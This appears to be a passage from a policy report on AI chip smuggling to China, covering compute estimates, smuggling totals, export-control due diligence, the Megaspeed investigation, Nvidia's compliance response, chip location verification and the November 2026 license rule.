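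Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named*, drew attention to the two types of gaming card in the case, which also complicate the estimate of computing power. The RTX 4090 had a US list price of $1,599 and does at least a sixth of an H100's 16-bit arithmetic, so it provides far more arithmetic per dollar than an H100. But it has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast link to other cards, which makes it a poor choice for training a large model.

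### What 8,500 H100s could calculate

A training run never reaches a chip's theoretical top speed, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. The fraction it achieves is called utilization. Meta reported 38 to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. For 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the sum is:

8,500 GPUs × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

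Training DeepSeek-V3, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek widely known in the winter of 2024–25, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of the total above. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb of six operations for each parameter the model uses on each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The company used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.8 million GPU-hours. With 8,500 H100s, it could have finished in about two weeks.

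Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B. So in 2024, a company with all 8,500 chips in one building could have trained a model of roughly GPT-4's scale in three months, if it also had the network, data and engineers.

A cluster equivalent to 8,500 H100s was small by 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data center with 100,000 H100s in 2024 and owned the equivalent of roughly 660,000 by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimated that Broadcom, which produces AI chips with Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or more than 8,500 every ten hours.

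No public document shows what anyone used these servers for. They may have gone to many buyers, who could have trained models, run existing ones for customers or rented the machines out. Reporting on the Chinese market suggests that smuggled chips are often divided among many buyers. According to Epoch AI, one vendor told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, although another described an order for 2,000.

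The 27 servers in the January 2024 order would have held 216 GPUs, an ordinary number for that market. Even if all of them were H100s, repeating DeepSeek-V3's training on them would have taken about a year and a half. They would have been more useful for running models or training small ones.

### Estimates of all smuggled chips

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. In the main early attempt, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, with a plausible range of 1% to 40%.

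In April 2026, Epoch AI published a larger estimate, that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

Epoch AI examined both the export and receiving ends of the trade. On the export side, it added up allegations from 2024 and 2025 about diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to cover undetected cases. Its median assumption was that journalists and investigators find a quarter of the trade. These adjustments produced an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

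On the Chinese side, Epoch AI, like CNAS, multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. After allowing for buyers who import chips without a dealer, it estimated a total of about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI repeated both calculations many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and averaged the results, giving more weight to the export side.

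The detection rate is little better than an educated guess. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, a range that changes the total eightfold. Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversions. One is the Supermicro case in New York, where the indictment alleges that "most of the servers" ordered by the intermediary went to China. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that, according to Bloomberg, had tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips in its data centers than it had imported. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

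Trade statistics provide a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A Chinese importer has little reason to hide the servers from customs, because selling them in China is legal, but the sender in Malaysia may want to avoid attention. Two countries' records of the same trade also often differ for innocent reasons, such as when the importing country records where goods were made and the exporting country records only their next stop. The $176 million that Earthmade allegedly received from Malaysian companies equals about 5% of the gap between the two countries' records.

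C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for restricted chips and concluded that its count almost certainly understated the number diverted. This supports the view that known cases are only part of the trade, but it doesn't show how much larger the whole trade is.

If the alleged Lui shipments amounted to 8,500 H100s, they were a small part of every central estimate:

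| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range | 8,500 as a share of the central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 6% |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 | 5% |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.3% |

The shares for 2024 are probably too high, because prosecutors say some of the alleged smuggling took place in 2023. Across Epoch AI's full range, the share of the cumulative total is between 0.5% and 3%.

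Epoch AI's list predates Lui's indictment and does not include the case. At 8,500 H100s, the case would have been the fourth largest entry, behind Supermicro, Megaspeed and an alleged diversion of about 10,000 H100s. The researchers expected the list to miss cases like this one, in which an alleged scheme of this size became public almost two years after it ended, but a single example is little evidence of how many others there are.

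### Whether smuggling matters to Chinese AI

People who doubt that smuggling makes much difference can point to China's legal chip purchases. About one million Nvidia GPUs arrived legally in 2024, while tens of thousands were probably smuggled, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis. Even CNAS's higher figure of 140,000 smuggled chips would be only about a seventh of the legal total.

The comparison looks different in computing power, because most of the legal chips were H800s and the much slower H20s. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government restricted them in April 2025. Epoch AI calculated that these were equal to only about 220,000 H100s, a third of its estimate for smuggled chips through 2025. That measure understates how well the H20 runs finished models, because it counts arithmetic speed and the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster.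 Smuggling probably mattered more for training, where the H20 is weakest.

DeepSeek is the skeptics' best historical example. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek says it later trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. So a well-run Chinese company could evidently build one of the leading models of its time without smuggled H100s.

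Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, described engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. About 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Chinese customers would need to rent only 7% of that rentable capacity to match Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power.

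Such rental was generally lawful until BIS acted on remote access in November 2026. For some users, it was still a poor substitute for having their own servers in China, because cloud companies had to screen customers against sanctions lists and respect limits on military use, and could cut a customer off. Users with their own servers don't depend on a provider that can do this.

Experts disagree more sharply about Chinese-made chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, forecast that Chinese factories could meet a large domestic demand for AI processors, and could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if they used all their advanced capacity for that. If so, smuggling is only a temporary source of chips. But SemiAnalysis was counting dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A finished AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*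 includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. On those figures, imported chips, legal or smuggled, will remain valuable for years.

The most direct evidence that restricted chips are reaching leading Chinese developers is in their models. Training starts from computer-generated random numbers, and faint traces of them survive in the finished model. Will DePue recovered those traces from published models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports his finding that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. He confirmed two of the matches on Blackwell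 chips.

The traces identify the hardware that created the starting numbers, which was probably but not necessarily the hardware that did the training. They don't show where the chips were, and the developers could have used data centers abroad, as Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) pointed out. The method reveals even less about chips like those in the Lui case. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, the generation of the H100, but that generation also includes the H800s that Nvidia sold lawfully in China.

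Chinese buyers seem to find smuggled Nvidia chips worth buying, although Nvidia supports only authorized products and calls smuggling a losing proposition. They spent more than $1 billion on restricted Nvidia chips in three months of 2025, according to a Financial Times investigation described in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Resale prices could be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Few companies would pay that if renting abroad or buying from Huawei served them as well. The premium would probably shrink if Beijing let in the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which have almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

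## What Nvidia and server makers are expected to check

Nvidia rarely sells an AI server to the company that will run it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which add other companies' components and supply the finished machines to data centers and cloud providers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). The trade alleged in the Lui case also involved a reseller, Earthmade, which bought servers from manufacturers and sold them to customers overseas.

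Each company in the supply chain usually knows its own customer but little about anyone further along. Nvidia knows how many chips a manufacturer buys. For large projects, it often also knows which data center they are for. The manufacturer knows every server's serial number and the reseller's name, but it may know the end user only from a form the reseller supplied. The reseller knows who placed the order and who is paying. A freight forwarder knows the delivery address and sometimes sees a second shipment leave soon after the first.

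Nvidia and the server manufacturer have the compliance departments, but the reseller has most of the information about the customer. A dishonest reseller can also split a large order among several manufacturers so that none sees the full quantity. Nvidia supplies them all but could add up the orders only if the manufacturers passed on the end users' names.

### What the export rules require of a seller

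The EAR forbid anyone to sell, ship, finance or service a controlled item knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. This covers sales within the United States, so a manufacturer could break the rule by selling to a Californian reseller it knew would send the servers to China without a license. A US seller does not, however, have to guarantee where a server will end up.

"Knowledge" under the EAR also covers deliberately avoiding the facts, which lawyers call willful blindness. BIS can treat what an employee knows as the company's knowledge, so a chief executive's ignorance would not protect a company whose sales manager knew that a customer was sending chips to China.

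BIS explains how to apply this standard in its "know your customer" guidance, a supplement to the EAR. If nothing about an order looks suspicious, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. If there is a red flag, meaning a sign that the goods may be going to an improper user or destination, the seller must ask questions. If the answers do not resolve the doubt, it should hold the order or consult BIS. BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the product.

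BIS's general list of red flags includes a customer with little or no business background, an offer of cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance, a refusal of routine installation or maintenance, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. It also includes a product that does not suit the buyer's business, such as sophisticated computers ordered for a small bakery.

In May 2025 BIS published more specific guidance on advanced chips. It advised sellers to check whether a customer was founded after the October 2022 controls, whether its parent company was in China, and whether the data center had enough electricity and other infrastructure to run the equipment. The guidance came after the orders Lui allegedly placed in 2023 and 2024, but a careful compliance officer could have thought of most of these questions without it.

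### An order for a lumber company

Suppose a reseller that has never bought from a manufacturer before orders 300 eight-GPU servers and names a Malaysian lumber company as the end user. At the average price in the January 2024 order, the servers would cost about $84 million. H100 servers use up to about 10 kilowatts each, so the company would need about 3 megawatts to run them all at full power, not counting cooling.

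A lumber company might use AI to grade boards, as sawmills already do with cameras and software, but that takes a few GPUs and this order contains 2,400. The mismatch resembles the one in BIS's bakery example, and the reseller is also new, so the manufacturer would have a duty to ask questions.

| What the reseller tells the manufacturer | What the manufacturer could check before shipping |
|---|---|
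| The lumber company is a Malaysian business | Its registration, founding date, owners and ultimate parent |
| It will use the servers itself | Its accounts and technical staff, and a call to a number found independently |
| It will install them at a stated address | Photographs, the power supply, or a visit to the site |
| It is paying for them | Which company's bank account the money came from |

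A phone call to the lumber company might be enough to stop the sale if nobody there had heard of the order. If a manager confirmed the order, the manufacturer would still have to ask why the company wanted the servers. Shipping them because the form was complete would be hard to defend, especially if a salesperson had joked about the lumber company in an email.

A smuggler could pass all of the checks by naming a real data center with enough power and having someone there to confirm the order.

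In the Lui case, the published allegations cover only what Lui and others told the manufacturers. Whether the manufacturers should have doubted those statements depends on which companies the end-user documents named, how big the orders were and how long the manufacturers had dealt with Earthmade. No manufacturer faces charges in the case.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The day after the Justice Department announced Lui's arrest, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. The criticism increased sharply in November, when news organizations investigated Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose missing chips make up a large part of Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

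McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* lists warning signs about Megaspeed that The New York Times had reported. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly incorporated Singaporean company. Three weeks before the ownership change, the US government had tightened the chip rules to block sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then obtained a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and spent the money on AI chips.

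Several of these facts match BIS's red flags, especially the new owner and the lack of a business background. Others have ordinary explanations, since new cloud companies often borrow heavily to buy chips once a large customer has signed up, and Chinese companies could generally rent computing power abroad at the time. The legal questions are whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company behind a Singaporean owner, in which case sellers needed a license, and whether Nvidia knew this or avoided finding out.

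On 17 November the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a chronology of an open investigation, which is unusual. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. BIS agents and Singaporean officers then inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department has led the criminal investigation since then.

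Even the "no sell" list may not have cut off Megaspeed's supply. McGuire wrote that the company reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist. Nvidia's refusal to deal with a company does little if the manufacturers Nvidia supplies keep selling to it.

Congress is also examining how the government handled the case. According to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, the New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators and claimed to have a senior Commerce official's agreement. Commerce denied that the official had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, dated the contact to August 2025 and identified the official as Kessler, the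 head of BIS.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more routine explanation, that Commerce paused because the Justice Department asked it to. Prosecutors often make such requests so that two sets of investigators do not question the same witnesses. The departments' chronology is consistent with that explanation but does not mention Teter, so it does not settle whether his contact had any effect. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the records by 1 December.

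Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, 黃 reported. It also said that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by mid-November.

### The letter to the Justice Department

Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists wrote to Attorney General Todd Blanche on 17 November, asking him to investigate what Nvidia knew. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that the signatories included a former inspector general of the CIA, a retired Army general and McGuire, who worked on chips in the Biden administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group, organized the letter.

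They asked whether Nvidia kept supplying customers or middlemen after seeing evidence that they were sending chips to China, and whether it had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations". These questions closely match the two ways of proving knowledge under the EAR. As evidence, the letter cited the series of smuggling prosecutions, including the $2.5 billion Supermicro case.

The prosecutions show that smugglers repeatedly obtained Nvidia's chips, and after the first few, Nvidia almost certainly knew about the general problem. But to build a case, investigators would need evidence that the company knew about a particular sale, such as an internal warning about a customer followed by a shipment to that customer. The Justice Department declined to discuss whether it was investigating. A person familiar with the matter said that Nvidia was not the target of any existing national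 security investigation.

### Huang's testimony in Congress

US export rules expect Nvidia and server makers to consider who will use their products, where, and for what purpose. The Commerce Department's "Know Your Customer" guidance lists warning signs, such as a buyer who is reluctant to discuss end use, an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A company that sees such signs is expected to look into them before shipping. Deliberately avoiding the facts doesn't protect it, because the rules allow knowledge of a violation to be inferred from willful avoidance.

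On 1 December, members of two House committees questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private for nearly 12 hours. He answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times by the committees' count, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Some of those answers were to questions about how Megaspeed made its money.

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Huang had answered truthfully, there was "absolutely a willful blindness" to the military uses of Nvidia's chips. The term has a narrower meaning in export law, where prosecutors would have to show that someone strongly suspected a diversion and avoided confirming it. The chief executive of a very large company may not know much about one customer. But Huang's poor memory would not clear Nvidia, since its compliance and sales staff may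 have known more.

Mast also said that Huang had "recanted" his earlier position that there was little or no smuggling. Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He said the problem occurred further down the supply chain, after manufacturers had built the chips into computers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military, Huang replied that the renters were "not my customers" and that identifying end users was a real problem.

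McGuire thought the senators most needed to establish how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, but Huang did not give them a number. He told Senator Katie Britt that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about from recent news reports. That answer is awkward for Nvidia because a supplier can look up a customer's affiliates before a sale.

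Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said, adding that to his knowledge law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Both accounts can be true if the request went to the company's lawyers and Huang was speaking only for himself.

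A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee's chair, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related records, and other senators proposed subpoenaing its directors. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick, to use if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

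### Nvidia's answer

Huang told both chambers that he believed Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting or would divert them. Combs (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*, called this his "firm belief". Huang said in his prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He also argued that shutting American suppliers out of China could help Huawei grow, but accepted that national security must determine which sales are allowed.

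Huang's position on smuggling has changed. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said* reported that he was once certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. In May 2025, he told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. That system was a full rack, many times heavier than an eight-GPU server. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records the same month, though Huang may not have known of the request when he spoke. According to McGuire, Huang told senators that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

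Nvidia made its first organizational response on 17 November, while Huang was out of office, by announcing a board committee on national security and export controls. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the committee, and Stephen Neal and John Dabiri are the other members. It will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to both the committee and the chief executive.

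On 30 November, the day before the House interview, Nvidia announced more changes. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, a new compliance chief will report to Huang and to the board. The second reporting line lets the compliance chief take a concern to the directors if Huang dismisses it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia is also setting up a team for national security and global intelligence, and will apply the new US remote-access rules worldwide.

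The most concrete change is that "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, must now install Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence is a free Nvidia tool that helps check where chips are. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, which gives them a commercial reason to accept monitoring.

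The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but not obviously the lumber company, which is not a cloud provider, or a trading company that resells servers. After the Senate hearing, Nvidia said Huang had "made clear" its compliance with export law and described the measures as strengthening its national security safeguards.

### How response times limit a chip's location

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It assesses location from data servers report about themselves and from latency, the time a message takes to travel.

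The latency check depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A computer at a known location sends the GPU a random number and starts a clock. The GPU signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, so another machine can't answer in its place, and sends it back. If the round trip takes time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the distance to the GPU can be no more than:

distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

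Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 150 kilometers of distance. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower and cables rarely run straight, so the real distance is usually much shorter than this limit.

Suppose a computer in Singapore checks a server that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometers away. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the server is within 1,200 kilometers of Singapore. It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Ho Chi Minh City, but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A reply from Hong Kong would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 26 through a perfectly straight fiber. A second checking computer in Kuala Lumpur could narrow the area.

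The method can confirm that a chip is near a place, because nobody can make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. But congestion or a deliberate delay by the owner can slow a reply, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the chip is far away.

### What the check would have revealed in 2024

Neither US law nor Nvidia required such checks when Lui allegedly ordered the 27 servers. If the servers had been enrolled, the check would not have stopped them from leaving Los Angeles or Kuala Lumpur, because they would have been switched off in their crates. Once in China, they could not have responded to a computer in Singapore quickly enough to appear to be in Malaysia. More likely, the new owner would have kept them offline, so they would not have responded at all.

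A failure to report could still have been useful. If 27 servers sold for a data center in Malaysia had not reported by the spring of 2024, the manufacturer would have had a reason to question Earthmade's next order. At that point, most of the ten months in which Malaysian companies allegedly paid Earthmade $176 million were still ahead. It would also have been hard to fool the check with dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case, because they had no working GPU to sign a reply.

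A location check would not have shown who owned the servers in China or whether Lui knew they were going there. It also would not have identified a Chinese customer using chips that stayed in Malaysia, because their location would have been correct. The RTX 4090 cards reportedly named in the indictment would have been harder to check, because Nvidia's gaming cards lack the security features used to verify an H100's identity.

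### Objections and the proposed law

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports his account, at least for cloud providers that cooperate.

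Customer cooperation is a more serious difficulty than the physics of locating a chip. Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept the tool. Some data centers keep their servers off the public internet for security, so a chip that fails to report its location has not necessarily been smuggled. Foreign buyers may also worry that a chip that reports its location to an American company could send other information, or that Washington could order Nvidia to disable it. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August that its chips had no backdoors or remote off switches and should never have them, because hackers could exploit them. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls.

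The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version of the bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, so it does not require measuring response times. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that one option is "periodic on-site audits" at the buyer's premises. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so the buyer could prepare for them. The alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case lend that objection some support.

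By early December, lawmakers were negotiating over whether to include the bill in the annual defense act, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Scott endorsed a group of chip bills that members of his committee want in the act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so even if the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

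## The November 2026 license rule for Malaysia and Singapore

In January 2024, an exporter could send 27 AI servers to a Malaysian-owned data center in Kuala Lumpur without a license from the US government. The same shipment has needed one since 19 November 2026, when a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule took effect for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

BIS released the text on 16 November as an interim final rule, which applies before the public has had a chance to comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) as its authority to skip the usual notice. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then change the rule.

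According to a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. This is unusual because BIS normally writes the export rules itself. The rule came while BIS was under scrutiny for its handling of the Megaspeed investigation.

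The press release does not mention Lui's arrest. Johnson instead connected the rule with Megaspeed and with Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia days earlier, after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. The law firm Wiley called the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, so work on it probably began before agents arrested Lui.

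### The license requirement and the exclusion for American companies

An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any of the five countries. The requirement also covers reexports from other countries and transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company that sells such servers to another Malaysian company may need a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Recent prosecutions support most of its list, since they involve alleged routes through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Brazil is also on the list, but none of the cases described earlier went through it. Some of the alleged routes passed through Taiwan, Japan and Canada, which are not listed, perhaps because their governments work more closely with Washington on export controls. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip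 Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also questioned the selection.

The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. If officials notice smugglers using a new route, the government can therefore close it without writing another rule. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. The agency could blacklist companies involved in the evasion.

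The new license requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership), has its headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can equip its own data center in Malaysia without waiting for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the exporter has to report the shipment. In early December, BIS had instructions on its website for submitting an "exclusion note" and warned that they might change.

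BIS presumably trusts American companies more because US investigators can demand their records and question their managers. But several smuggling cases centered on American companies, including Hao Global in Houston, which pleaded guilty. A dishonest reseller in California might set up a Malaysian subsidiary and name it as the recipient. Under the wording of the rule's summary, the subsidiary would qualify because its parent is American. BIS would at least have a report of the shipment, and the subsidiary would break the law if it passed the servers to a Chinese buyer without a license.

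The rule gives exporters a 30-day grace period for shipments already in transit that meet certain conditions, according to Morrison Foerster.

The published regulations were stricter before the change. As late as June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, although BIS was not enforcing it. An exporter who read only the regulations would have thought that exports to Malaysia already required a license. The new rule replaced the worldwide requirement with one that covers a shorter list of countries and that BIS intends to enforce.

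### The separate control on remote computing

A Chinese company can also use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, without bringing it to China. The November rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The requirement depends on where the customers have their headquarters, although Johnson described it as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

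BIS set the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A data center would reach the threshold with 95 servers containing eight H100s each, or with about 330 B200 GPUs. If the 27 servers in the Lui case all contained H100s, their combined TPP would have been about 3.4 million, or 28% of the threshold.

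A customer who stayed just below the limit could still repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months. Training a larger model would take much longer. When data centers share work as a single system, BIS counts their chips together to stop an operator from dividing a large cluster into several small ones on paper.

The control also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Operators that provided significant computing power to such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. The rule exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

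Until November, BIS had generally treated remote computing as outside its export rules. Wiley traced this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's new statements about the legal status of earlier data-center arrangements open to challenge. A company that relied on the old opinions would have a natural argument against those statements.

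### What would happen to the 27-server order now

Suppose a manufacturer sells 27 H100 servers to a Californian reseller, which ships them to a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur. That company sells them to a buyer in China. The table compares the license requirements when each seller makes truthful declarations and has no reason to suspect the next step.

| Transaction | January 2024 | Since 19 November 2026 |
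|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer sells to the reseller in California | No license | No license |
| Reseller ships to a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur | No license | License |
| Reseller ships to an American company's data center in Kuala Lumpur | No license | No license, but the exporter must report |
| Malaysian-owned company sells to another Malaysian-owned company | No license | License |
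| Malaysian-owned company ships to China | License | License |

The manufacturer's sale is still a domestic transaction, so the manufacturer would rely on the reseller's end-user statement much as before. But the reseller would have to apply to BIS for a license before shipping. Under the regulations that CustomsMobile published in August 2026, an application for chips of this kind had to include a purchase order. BIS could compare the buyer on the purchase order with the end user named in the application.

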